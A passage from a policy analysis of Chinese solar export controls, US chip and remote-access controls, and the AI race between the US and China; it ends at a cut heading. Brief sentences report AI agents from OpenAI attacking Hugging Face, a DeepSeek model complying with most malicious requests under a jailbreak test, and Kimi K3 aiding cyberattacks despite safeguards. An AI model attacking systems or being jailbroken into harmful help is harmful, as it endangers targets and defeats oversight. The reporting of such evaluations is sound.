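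In April 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to equipment makers about limiting exports of their most advanced solar machines. A month later, new rules made it harder for Chinese companies to get approval for investments abroad. *Solar Manufacturing in Asia at a Crossroads* (Pitt, Movalia and Jain, 2026) says that one aim was to keep technology and skilled people in China.

### What the October 2026 draft would ban

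On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine (KSAT). The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for 26. The commerce ministry said it included solar technology because it has more and more uses in spacecraft, defence and unmanned vehicles (statement reprinted in ITHome, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026).

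The table gives the main solar entries, based on Shanghai Metals Market's *China Proposes Tighter Solar Technology Export Controls* (2026).

| Stage | Banned | Allowed with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | Large fluidised-bed processes | Engineering for production lines of 30,000 tonnes a year or more |
| Wafers | Methods for making wafers 70 micrometres thick or less | Large crystal-pulling furnaces; some methods for slicing wafers of 130 micrometres or less |
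| Cells | Perovskite and tandem cells above set sizes and efficiencies; some edge treatments for thin cells | Key processes for TOPCon, HJT and XBC cells |

In a fluidised-bed process, gas keeps small particles floating while they react or grow. Manufacturers can use it to make polysilicon with less energy than the standard method, which grows silicon on hot rods. Perovskites are a newer family of light-absorbing crystals, and a tandem cell puts a layer of perovskite on silicon to capture more of the sun's spectrum. TOPCon, heterojunction (HJT) and back-contact (XBC) cells are high-efficiency designs that use ordinary silicon. XBC cells have their metal contacts on the back, where they don't block light.

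Most of the proposed bans concern products that few factories make yet. Ordinary panels use wafers of roughly 130 micrometres, so a ban on methods for making 70-micrometre wafers wouldn't stop anyone from building a standard factory. The licence requirements matter more for the next few years because they cover much of what a company would want to buy today. At China's 2025 ratio of polysilicon to wafers, a 30,000-tonne line supplies about 15 GW of panels a year. A foreign company could build smaller lines to stay below the limit, but its costs would probably be higher.

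The draft covers certain machines if they contain a controlled technology, but it doesn't restrict finished polysilicon, wafers, cells or panels. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) points out that the catalogue doesn't normally include equipment, and that solar companies get none of the exemptions offered for AI and biomedicine.

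To get a licence, an exporter would first have to ask officials for permission to negotiate, and they would have 30 business days to answer. After signing a contract, the exporter would apply for the licence itself, which could take another 15 business days. The two steps could therefore take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. That delay would matter little for a factory that takes years to build, so the draft would do serious harm only if officials refused licences or ignored their own deadlines.

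China could also slow a foreign factory after the machines arrive. Shanghai Metals Market says that a new plant often needs months of adjustment and technical support to reach full output, and that later upgrades may involve controlled technology. But routine servicing of equipment China has already delivered shouldn't normally need a new licence.

### Since the consultation closed

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Five days later, *Chinese solar cell exports rose 21% in October* (UA.News, 2026) reported that the authorities were still considering the controls. There is no sign that the authorities had published a final catalogue by early December. In 2023, the government took nearly eleven months after the comment period to publish one. At the same pace, the new catalogue would come out in October 2027.

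One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect on 16 October. Companies must now register exports of the listed technologies with the ministry beforehand, including transfers that were already under way on that date. Registration lets officials see who is selling what to whom, but it does not ban or approve the exports.

The government might drop the solar entries again, as it did in 2023. But this time the ministry says it consulted the main companies before it published the draft. Chinese solar manufacturers have also lost a lot of money since 2023, so they have more reason to fear new competitors. The final list will probably be narrower than the draft but still include some solar technology.

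### What has happened in India

India gives some idea of what restrictions on solar machinery can do. It can assemble about 200 GW of panels a year but has only 27 GW of cell capacity by the government's count, and 16 to 18 GW in practice. *China proposes ban on export of 12 solar manufacturing technologies* (Singh, 2026) cites a study that found India imports 70% to 100% of its equipment for making wafers, cells and modules.

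By July 2026 nearly a third of India's 140 small and medium-sized panel makers had stopped production, and some were waiting up to eight months for cells. The immediate cause was an Indian rule that, from 1 June, required many solar projects to use Indian-made cells, which the country's factories couldn't make enough of. China had been willing to sell India finished cells, and India's cell imports, about 95% of them Chinese, rose 37% in the last financial year.

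Chinese restrictions probably made it harder for India to build the solar cell factories it lacks. Six manufacturers told Reuters that the curbs would delay their plants, and a consultant at EUPD Research expects India to need three to five years to close the gap. But Chetan Shah, who chairs the panel maker Solex Energy, said India's 18 months' notice was too short anyway, because companies also had to find land and raw materials and master a complicated process. No one has measured how much of the delay China's curbs caused.

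Even a long delay to these factories would not necessarily leave India short of electricity. If India builds less solar, it will mostly burn more coal, as China would.

### Do the controls create competitors?

Some Indian manufacturers are already looking for other suppliers, particularly in Germany, according to Mint's *Indian solar manufacturers look to Germany as China proposes curbs*. German companies, which once supplied Chinese factories, could win back some business if Chinese competitors had to refuse orders.

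Analysts disagree about the effect on India partly because they consider different periods. India Ratings expects delays or higher costs for new ingot and wafer plants (EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 12 Solar Manufacturing Technologies* (2026)). The brokerage JM Financial also expects short-term disruption, but thinks the controls could eventually push Indian companies to make more of their own materials (Financial Express' *China eyes curbs on 12 solar technologies* (2026)).

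A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), argues the opposite, that China has created competitors in the past by exporting its technology and production lines and should now keep the best of both at home. China's own solar industry supports this, since it grew by buying production lines from the West.

Both arguments can be right, because refusing to sell machines slows a competitor at first but also gives other equipment makers a market. How long the slowdown lasts depends on how much the buyer can already do for itself. The Soviet Union had turbine factories to expand, whereas India has only about 2 GW of wafer capacity and no commercial polysilicon plant. Pitt and colleagues argue that new producers of these materials need billions of dollars, years of experience and steady government support. Chinese controls would therefore probably hold back foreign competitors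 for several years before helping them.

### Tesla's factories in Texas

In the United States, Tesla has the most to lose. It aims to have 100 GW of solar manufacturing, starting from raw materials, ready by the end of 2028. According to a Reuters report reprinted as Newsmax's *Tesla in Talks for $2.9 Billion Chinese Solar Deal* (2026), Chinese companies were to deliver $2.9 billion of equipment before autumn 2026. Some of the machines needed export approval even under the existing rules, and Suzhou Maxwell, a leading candidate to supply them, was seeking it.

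It isn't publicly known whether China approved the sale, but Tesla has continued to prepare its factories. In October a Texas county approved up to 35 years of tax breaks for a $10 billion Tesla solar plant (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's $10B solar factory could get 35 years of tax breaks*). That suggests Tesla still expects to get the machines, though it doesn't prove that any have arrived.

Another dispute shows how few suppliers Tesla has. The Chinese company Jingsheng is reportedly supplying Tesla's crystal-pulling furnaces, and a competitor, Linton, which is also Chinese-owned, is suing Jingsheng in Texas over patents (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's solar factory dragged into patent war between Chinese suppliers*). American panel makers told the Biden administration in 2024 that they had nowhere outside China to buy such machines. The administration exempted solar manufacturing equipment from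 tariffs, and the Trump administration has extended the exemption.

Tesla is already behind its target for at least one stage. It now plans to build a $3.1 billion polysilicon plant by 2030, according to *Tesla plans US$3.1 billion polysilicon facility in Texas by 2030* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). But there is no public evidence that Chinese restrictions caused this delay or have delayed any other American solar factory, and polysilicon plants take years to build in any case.

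Tesla's factories could have a large effect on the American power supply if they reached their target of making 100 GW of solar panels a year, more than twice the capacity the United States installed in 2025. In a sunny place such as West Texas, 100 GW of panels would generate roughly 200 TWh a year, more than all of China's data centres used in 2025.

Losing the Chinese machines would still do little to slow American AI in the next few years. Data-centre developers need only finished panels, which the Chinese draft leaves them free to import. American import barriers make those panels expensive, but even at 40 cents per watt, a panel in West Texas adds only about 1.7 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, on the same financing terms as the earlier Chinese example. A developer that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection can easily afford that.

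A Chinese ban on finished panels, cells and wafers would be much more serious. American factories can make far more panels than cells or wafers, and many suppliers elsewhere in Asia use Chinese wafers. American tariffs have also reduced the alternatives. Pitt and colleagues found that existing and planned panel manufacturing capacity in Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Cambodia fell by 29 GW in a year, or nearly 40%, after heavy new duties.

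### Batteries and transformers

A Chinese ban on battery exports would probably affect American data centres sooner than a ban on solar panel exports. Data centres use batteries for backup and to smooth sudden jumps in demand, and a site that relies on solar power needs far more of them to run through the night. China makes nearly all of the world's lithium iron phosphate cells, the cheap type used in most large storage systems. South Korean companies and Tesla make some in the United States, but they couldn't quickly replace all the Chinese supply.

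Based on figures from Newkirk and colleagues, a three-month wait for batteries could cost the owner of 100,000 H100s over $500 million, unless the owner could install the chips elsewhere or use gas power instead.

China has less control over the supply of transformers, because the United States can also buy them from countries such as Mexico and South Korea and makes some itself. But American buyers already face long waits, and losing any large supplier would make those waits longer.

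### What each side could withhold

The table compares these goods with those the United States and its allies could withhold from China. The timings are rough judgements for a ban that covers both new orders and deliveries already due.

| Item withheld | By whom | When the buyer would notice | What would soften the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage batteries | China | Within months | Korean and American factories, gas power |
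| Yttrium for turbine coatings | China | When stocks run low | Government and company stockpiles |
| Transformers | China | Within months for some projects | Other foreign suppliers |
| Solar manufacturing machines | China | One to three years | Imported panels, German machines |
| High-purity quartz | United States | Within months | Idle furnaces, Chinese quartz |
| Large gas turbines | United States, Germany and Japan | Around 2030 | Coal plants, batteries |
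| Reactor parts | United States | Several years | Chinese reactor designs, coal plants |

China would have the advantage in such an exchange. It has spare power plants and short waits for grid connections, so losing one kind of equipment would barely affect its data centres. American developers are already short of power, and some of the quickest ways to get more depend on Chinese goods. An American embargo meant to slow Chinese AI could therefore slow American AI more.

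The risk of Chinese retaliation is a strong reason against energy controls, but retaliating would also hurt China. Its solar equipment makers are short of orders at home and need foreign customers. Cutting off battery exports would also hurt Chinese manufacturers and give American buyers a lasting reason to choose Korean batteries.

China may also restrict some of these goods whatever the United States does. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) argues that Chinese regulators are looking for new sources of leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths, and that India is a particular target. If that is right, the United States wouldn't secure access to Chinese solar machines by refraining from energy controls.

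But the October draft still allows exports of finished panels, and the battery rules China suspended in 2025 mainly covered the technology, materials and machines for making batteries. Chinese companies therefore still have good reason to sell Americans the finished goods that data centres need most. An openly hostile energy embargo might persuade Beijing to restrict those goods too.

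## Chip export controls compared with energy controls

The existing US export controls meant to slow Chinese AI cover chips rather than energy. They have been in force for four years, long enough to judge what made them work or fail and whether energy controls could work the same way.

### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI accelerators and the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that it could sell without a licence. A year later BIS restricted those chips too, along with more manufacturing equipment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies in other countries (BIS, *Guidance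 Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). In December 2024 BIS added the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that accelerators need.

Since then the policy has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July.

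In January 2026 BIS made it easier to get a licence for some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Under one condition, published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. But China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

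The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and the rule is meant to stop them from getting around the controls that way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### What the controls have done to Chinese compute

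The best evidence comes from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and at most 6% at the top of its range. Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Part of this gap would exist without any controls, because Nvidia had a long head start. The clearest evidence that the controls matter comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and HBM from South Korea, so Huawei used foreign parts when it could get them. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will still depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China's main memory maker,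 CXMT, has started producing a more advanced type, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

Satellite images show a similar gap between Chinese and American data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has as much compute as 81,000 H100s. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

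Chinese companies also say they are short of chips. After the November rule, Tencent's president admitted that its model training would slow down, and Alibaba's chief executive said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years.

### The dispute over whether they work

Critics point out that Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. The best Chinese models have been only about six months behind, according to Hindustan Times. If China can stay that close with so few chips, chips may matter less than the designers of the controls assumed.

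DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the usual example in debates over whether chip export controls work. It trained its V3 model with 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but rejected the idea that developers no longer need huge numbers of chips. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments or the chips that serve the model to users.

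The small gap between models also partly reflects leaks in the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented foreign computing provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of American models, which reduces the compute they need. The small gap therefore doesn't show that they could keep up using only Chinese chips. DeepSeek may soon provide a better test, since it has reportedly been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips (Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*).

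Another objection is that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese chips to displace most foreign ones. But if Nvidia sold nothing in China, Huawei and its domestic competitors could have nearly the whole market and still make far too few chips to meet the country's demand for compute.

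How fast Chinese chips improve matters more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that the best American chips will go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by 2027. Epoch AI's forecast is nearly the same, but both rely on the companies' published plans, so neither independently confirms the other. Huawei has since brought some of its plans forward, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still expect it to be about four years behind in 2030.

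The controls have probably cost China a lot of compute, then, but their effect on its models is smaller and harder to measure.

### Five tests for a control

Five factors help explain why chip controls have had an effect and energy controls probably wouldn't. The table compares advanced chips with solar panels and with large gas turbines, which are the most promising energy chokepoint.

| Test | Advanced chips | Solar panels | Large gas turbines |
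|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One maker of the most advanced lithography machines, three main makers of HBM | Many, mostly Chinese | Three companies with about 80% of the market |
| China's substitutes | Weaker domestic chips | Its own panels | Coal plants, batteries, smaller turbines |
| Link to AI | Close | Very weak | Very weak |
| Tracing | Easy for the machines, hard for the chips | Hard | Fairly easy |
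| Harm to others | Lost sales, delays for other chip users, retaliation | More coal smoke, retaliation | More coal smoke, retaliation |

Chip factories use lithography to print circuits. A machine shines light through a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, and the factory then etches the pattern into the wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer details. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government hasn't let it ship any to China.

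SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, uses older machines that print with 193-nanometre light. It can still print fine details by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but each extra step takes time and can ruin the chip. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is about to use. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

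Solar power has no equivalent of ASML for export controls to target, because China makes both its own panels and the machines used to produce them. Large gas turbines have few suppliers, but coal plants could replace the electricity from both gas plants and solar farms. The closest substitute for an EUV machine is SMIC's method, which produces fewer and worse chips.

Companies buy accelerator chips mainly for AI, though the chips also do other work, such as scientific simulations. AI uses only about half a percent of China's electricity, and the rest goes to households, factories and other users. If a shortage cut everyone's supply by the same percentage, these users would lose about 200 kilowatt-hours for every one that AI lost. In practice the ratio would probably be higher, because officials could protect the data centres.

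Chip controls aren't perfectly targeted either. The November rule also made it harder for chip factories to ship advanced designs to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments, including to phone makers such as Xiaomi. But delaying phones does much less harm than cutting power to a water pump.

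**Tracing.** Accelerators are small and extremely valuable. One of Nvidia's B300 chips costs roughly $40,000, about the same as 600 of the largest solar panels at 2025 prices. Chips are therefore easier to hide than panels and much more profitable to smuggle, so they are no easier to trace than energy equipment. Lithography machines are easier to trace because they are huge and ASML sells so few that it knows who has each one. Its engineers also help keep them running. Large gas turbines are also easier to trace, as Siemens' turbines in Crimea showed, although tracing them there didn't get them back.

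Chip controls cost American companies sales and annoy friendly governments. The November rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the rule will also disrupt some chip designers in countries outside the dispute, such as Israel.

Chip controls also provoke retaliation from China. In 2025 the United States extended its controls to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms on its blacklists, and China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earths. Washington then suspended the new rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). China threatened countermeasures again after the remote-access rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Energy controls would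 carry the same risk of retaliation but affect AI much less. If they caused a real shortage, most of the people they hurt would have no connection to AI.

### When a worse chip is worth running

Some AI policy writers doubt that chip controls can keep computing out of China for long. They argue that data centres move to wherever the combined cost of chips and power is lowest, so cheap Chinese electricity could make less efficient chips worth running. If they are right, raising energy prices in China might support the chip controls.

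The argument depends on a simple condition. Suppose that a Chinese chip does a fraction *e* of the work that the best foreign chip does with the same electricity, and that Chinese power costs a fraction *p* of the foreign price. The Chinese chip has the lower electricity bill for the same work if:

p < e

A chip that is 25% as efficient therefore needs power at less than 25% of the foreign price.

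China doesn't currently meet this condition. In Weijin Research's comparison of Huawei's CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 rack, *e* is 0.43 and *p* is 0.62. To meet the condition, Chinese data centres would have to pay less than 3.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, but even the subsidised price is 5.6 cents. If Nvidia's claim that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt is right, the CloudMatrix would need power at about 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour to match it.

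But the condition covers only the electricity bill, which is a small part of the cost. If electricity is 7% of the cost of an American data centre, a Chinese one doing the same work with free power would still cost more if its other expenses were over 7.5% higher. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar of chip price as the best version of the Ascend 950, so on that measure even free electricity would not make up the difference.

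The argument is stronger for work that depends on memory bandwidth, including much of the work of answering users' requests. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The price of power could then influence where a company puts its data centre, though Nvidia would still have the advantage of better software.

Most Chinese companies can't freely choose between the two chips. For a company that already owns Huawei chips, running them is worthwhile if their output is worth more than the electricity they use. The Inner Mongolia site provides a check on that electricity cost. Cottier and Bye estimate that its four AI buildings can supply 286 MW to computing equipment, and three of them are running. If those three have three-quarters of the capacity, the site needs about 2.6 kW for every H100's worth of compute. Including cooling, that electricity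 costs about 29 cents an hour at the average Chinese industrial price, compared with 10 cents for an actual H100.

If Huawei's customers valued that compute at the H100's rental price of $2.82, the site would be worth running until electricity reached about 85 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly ten times the current average. So the argument is right that inefficient chips can be worth running, but this is mainly because compute is scarce rather than because power is cheap.

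### When energy controls would add something

Energy controls could still matter if there physically wasn't enough power. The compute a country can use is limited by either its chips or its power, whichever runs out first:

usable compute = the smaller of (number of chips × work per chip) and (available power × work per unit of power)

Cutting the power supply doesn't reduce compute as long as chips are the limit. ChinaTalk gives the example of a 400 MW building, which could hold enough Huawei systems for about 128,000 petaFLOPS. If the operator has only enough chips to fill 60% of the building, it could lose 20% of its power without losing any compute. If the building is full, the same cut would reduce its compute by about 26,000 petaFLOPS. A building full of Nvidia's GB200 racks would also lose 20%, but would still have nearly twice as much compute as the Huawei building.

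Energy controls would therefore add most to chip controls if China had plenty of inefficient chips and too little power. China may move in that direction. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Huawei would then be limited less by how many chips it can make and more by how good they are.

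Chip controls limit the number of chips China has, which delays the point at which it runs short of power. They also keep those chips inefficient, which brings that point closer because China needs more electricity for the same work. At present the shortage of chips matters much more, so an energy control would add almost nothing to the controls already in place.

### Renting computers abroad

Chinese companies can also avoid both limits by renting computers in other countries over the internet, which requires neither chips nor electricity in China. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 in Japan. Such arrangements were generally legal until November 2026.

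ChinaTalk estimates that renting provides about a fifth of China's compute, close to the Institute for Progress's figure. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Most of the foreign sites that researchers can link to Chinese customers are in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore.

Running 1.2 million H100s would take about 1.4 GW, and newer chips need less for the same work. None of that power comes from the Chinese grid, so energy controls on China wouldn't affect the supply. They might increase demand for it, since a company that couldn't get enough power in Guangdong would have another reason to rent computing capacity in Malaysia.

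The November rule is meant to close this gap by restricting the supply of chips. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more compute than about 760 H100s provide. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule actually blocks delays China's most advanced compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. By comparison, doubling the Chinese electricity price would delay a developer using H100s by about eight days, assuming the fast growth rate used earlier.

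ChinaTalk's headline estimate of six months therefore holds only if the rule stops roughly half of the rented compute, and it is too early to know whether it will. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users, and officials will have to decide how much that covers. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but Commerce has to enforce it, and ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will do so firmly. There is also some legal uncertainty. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power.

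Tan also describes reasons not to restrict rented computing. American intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese AI from how customers use American cloud services, and Washington can't use a restriction as a threat after imposing it. Cutting off foreign rentals could also push Chinese companies to rent inside the United States, which the November rule doesn't yet cover. They would then compete with American developers for chips and scarce American electricity.

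## Whether slowing China would slow AI overall

A delay in China would slow AI worldwide only if it also slowed the leading companies, which are American.

### China's share of the world's AI compute

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data, shows the American share rising from between 60% and 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

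Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute vary with the counting method. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), excluding smuggled chips and computers they rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives about 11%, measured by how much power the chips use. Measuring by power raises China's share because its chips need more electricity for the same work. The forecast assumes a Chinese share of about 15% by 2031.

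The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if China's 10% share of world compute disappeared, world supply would reach any given level about six weeks later. If China lost only a tenth of its compute, the delay would be four days. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, so other customers would quickly buy foreign chips that China couldn't power. Both estimates are therefore probably too high.

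### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, American companies have built the most capable AI model at any given time, according to Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Government testers have found similar gaps. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind (The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*). The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).

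In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that immediately topped a popular coding leaderboard. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. The US and British governments tested how well models could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and NIST published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models scored 76.2% on average and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind overall.

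Users see a smaller difference. Stanford University found that the top American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, MeriTalk reports. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But votes on everyday requests are weak evidence of how models perform on the hardest tasks, which matter most for the frontier.

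Heffernan also reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the American lead is about 6.5 months but would be about 13 without distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If that is right, Chinese developers rely partly on American models to catch up, so a slowdown in the United States would also slow China to some extent. This weakens the argument that slowing down is too risky for American developers.

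### Why the frontier might not move

The frontier at any moment is simply the better of the two countries' best models:

frontier = the better of (best American model, best Chinese model)

Delaying Chinese models would directly slow the frontier of AI only if China had been about to overtake the United States. If China is seven months behind and its electricity price doubles, it will fall about eight days further behind, based on the earlier estimate for a developer using H100s.

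Whether that matters depends on which danger a control is meant to reduce. The date of the first model anywhere that can do something catastrophic depends on the leader's progress. China matters more for how many people can use such a model, because its developers release many of their best models as open weights. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the testers found that Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks even with its safeguards in place. Slowing China could delay the date when anyone can download a dangerous model, even if the frontier advanced at the same pace. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

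That benefit may shrink even if no one imposes energy controls. KSAT reports that China's October draft would let officials restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which is above that threshold.

### Could a weaker China slow American developers?

American AI developers compete mainly with each other, so losing Chinese competitors would probably change little for them. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

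Weaker Chinese competition could speed up American AI. Free Chinese models give businesses a reason not to pay for American ones, which leaves American developers with less money for chips. Turbines withheld from China could also go to American data centres that are waiting for power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100 MW data centre in the United States and estimates that opening a year late would cost its owner $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled. American developers would therefore pay well for a turbine that arrived early.

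Researchers around the world also build on open Chinese models, and they would have less to work with if Chinese developers slowed down. Some of that work helps defenders. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models to fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. But the leading developers would lose little, because new methods mostly spread from them to everyone else. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, sometimes with much less compute (Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*). Ideas also spread to the leaders, since DeepSeek has published many of its methods.

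The remaining possibility is that American companies and politicians would feel less need to hurry. Fear of China does affect the American debate. After Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States shouldn't slow AI down with excessive regulation. Mowshowitz complains that people use each new Chinese model as an argument against any AI rules.

If China fell further behind, that argument would lose some of its force. But safety rules may not require a bigger lead, because some take very little compute to follow. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the main American bills focus on a few requirements, such as making the largest companies publish the rules they set for their models' behaviour.

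### Would a bigger lead make American developers more careful?

The American developer Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. It therefore wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, through tighter chip controls and action against distillation rather than energy controls. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a CAISI test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

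Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, of the Carnegie Endowment, also want democracies to gain ground relative to China, but they don't want the world to build AI data centres faster overall.

How much compute China would have to lose to fall that far behind depends on how fast its compute normally grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, a delay of *d* years requires losing a fraction 1 − *g*^(−*d*) of it. The table assumes that China starts seven months behind and that a delay in its compute delays its models by the same amount of time.

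| American lead | Extra delay needed | Loss if compute grows 5-fold a year | Loss if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 months | 49% | 32% |
| 18 months | 11 months | 77% | 57% |
| 24 months | 17 months | 90% | 73% |

Energy controls couldn't plausibly do this. Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, by ChinaTalk's estimate, so they wouldn't lose 90% even if every data centre in China shut down. Distillation would also let them make up for some of the lost compute.

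Even a two-year lead would improve safety only if American developers used the time for safety work. So far they have used their growing advantage in chips to build more computing capacity. The American share of new compute rose from about 60% to 78% while the total more than doubled every year. This is an imperfect test, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over part of that time, so American developers may not have felt more secure in their lead. But an energy control would not require them to slow down, and they could keep racing each other even if China fell behind.

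### How China might respond

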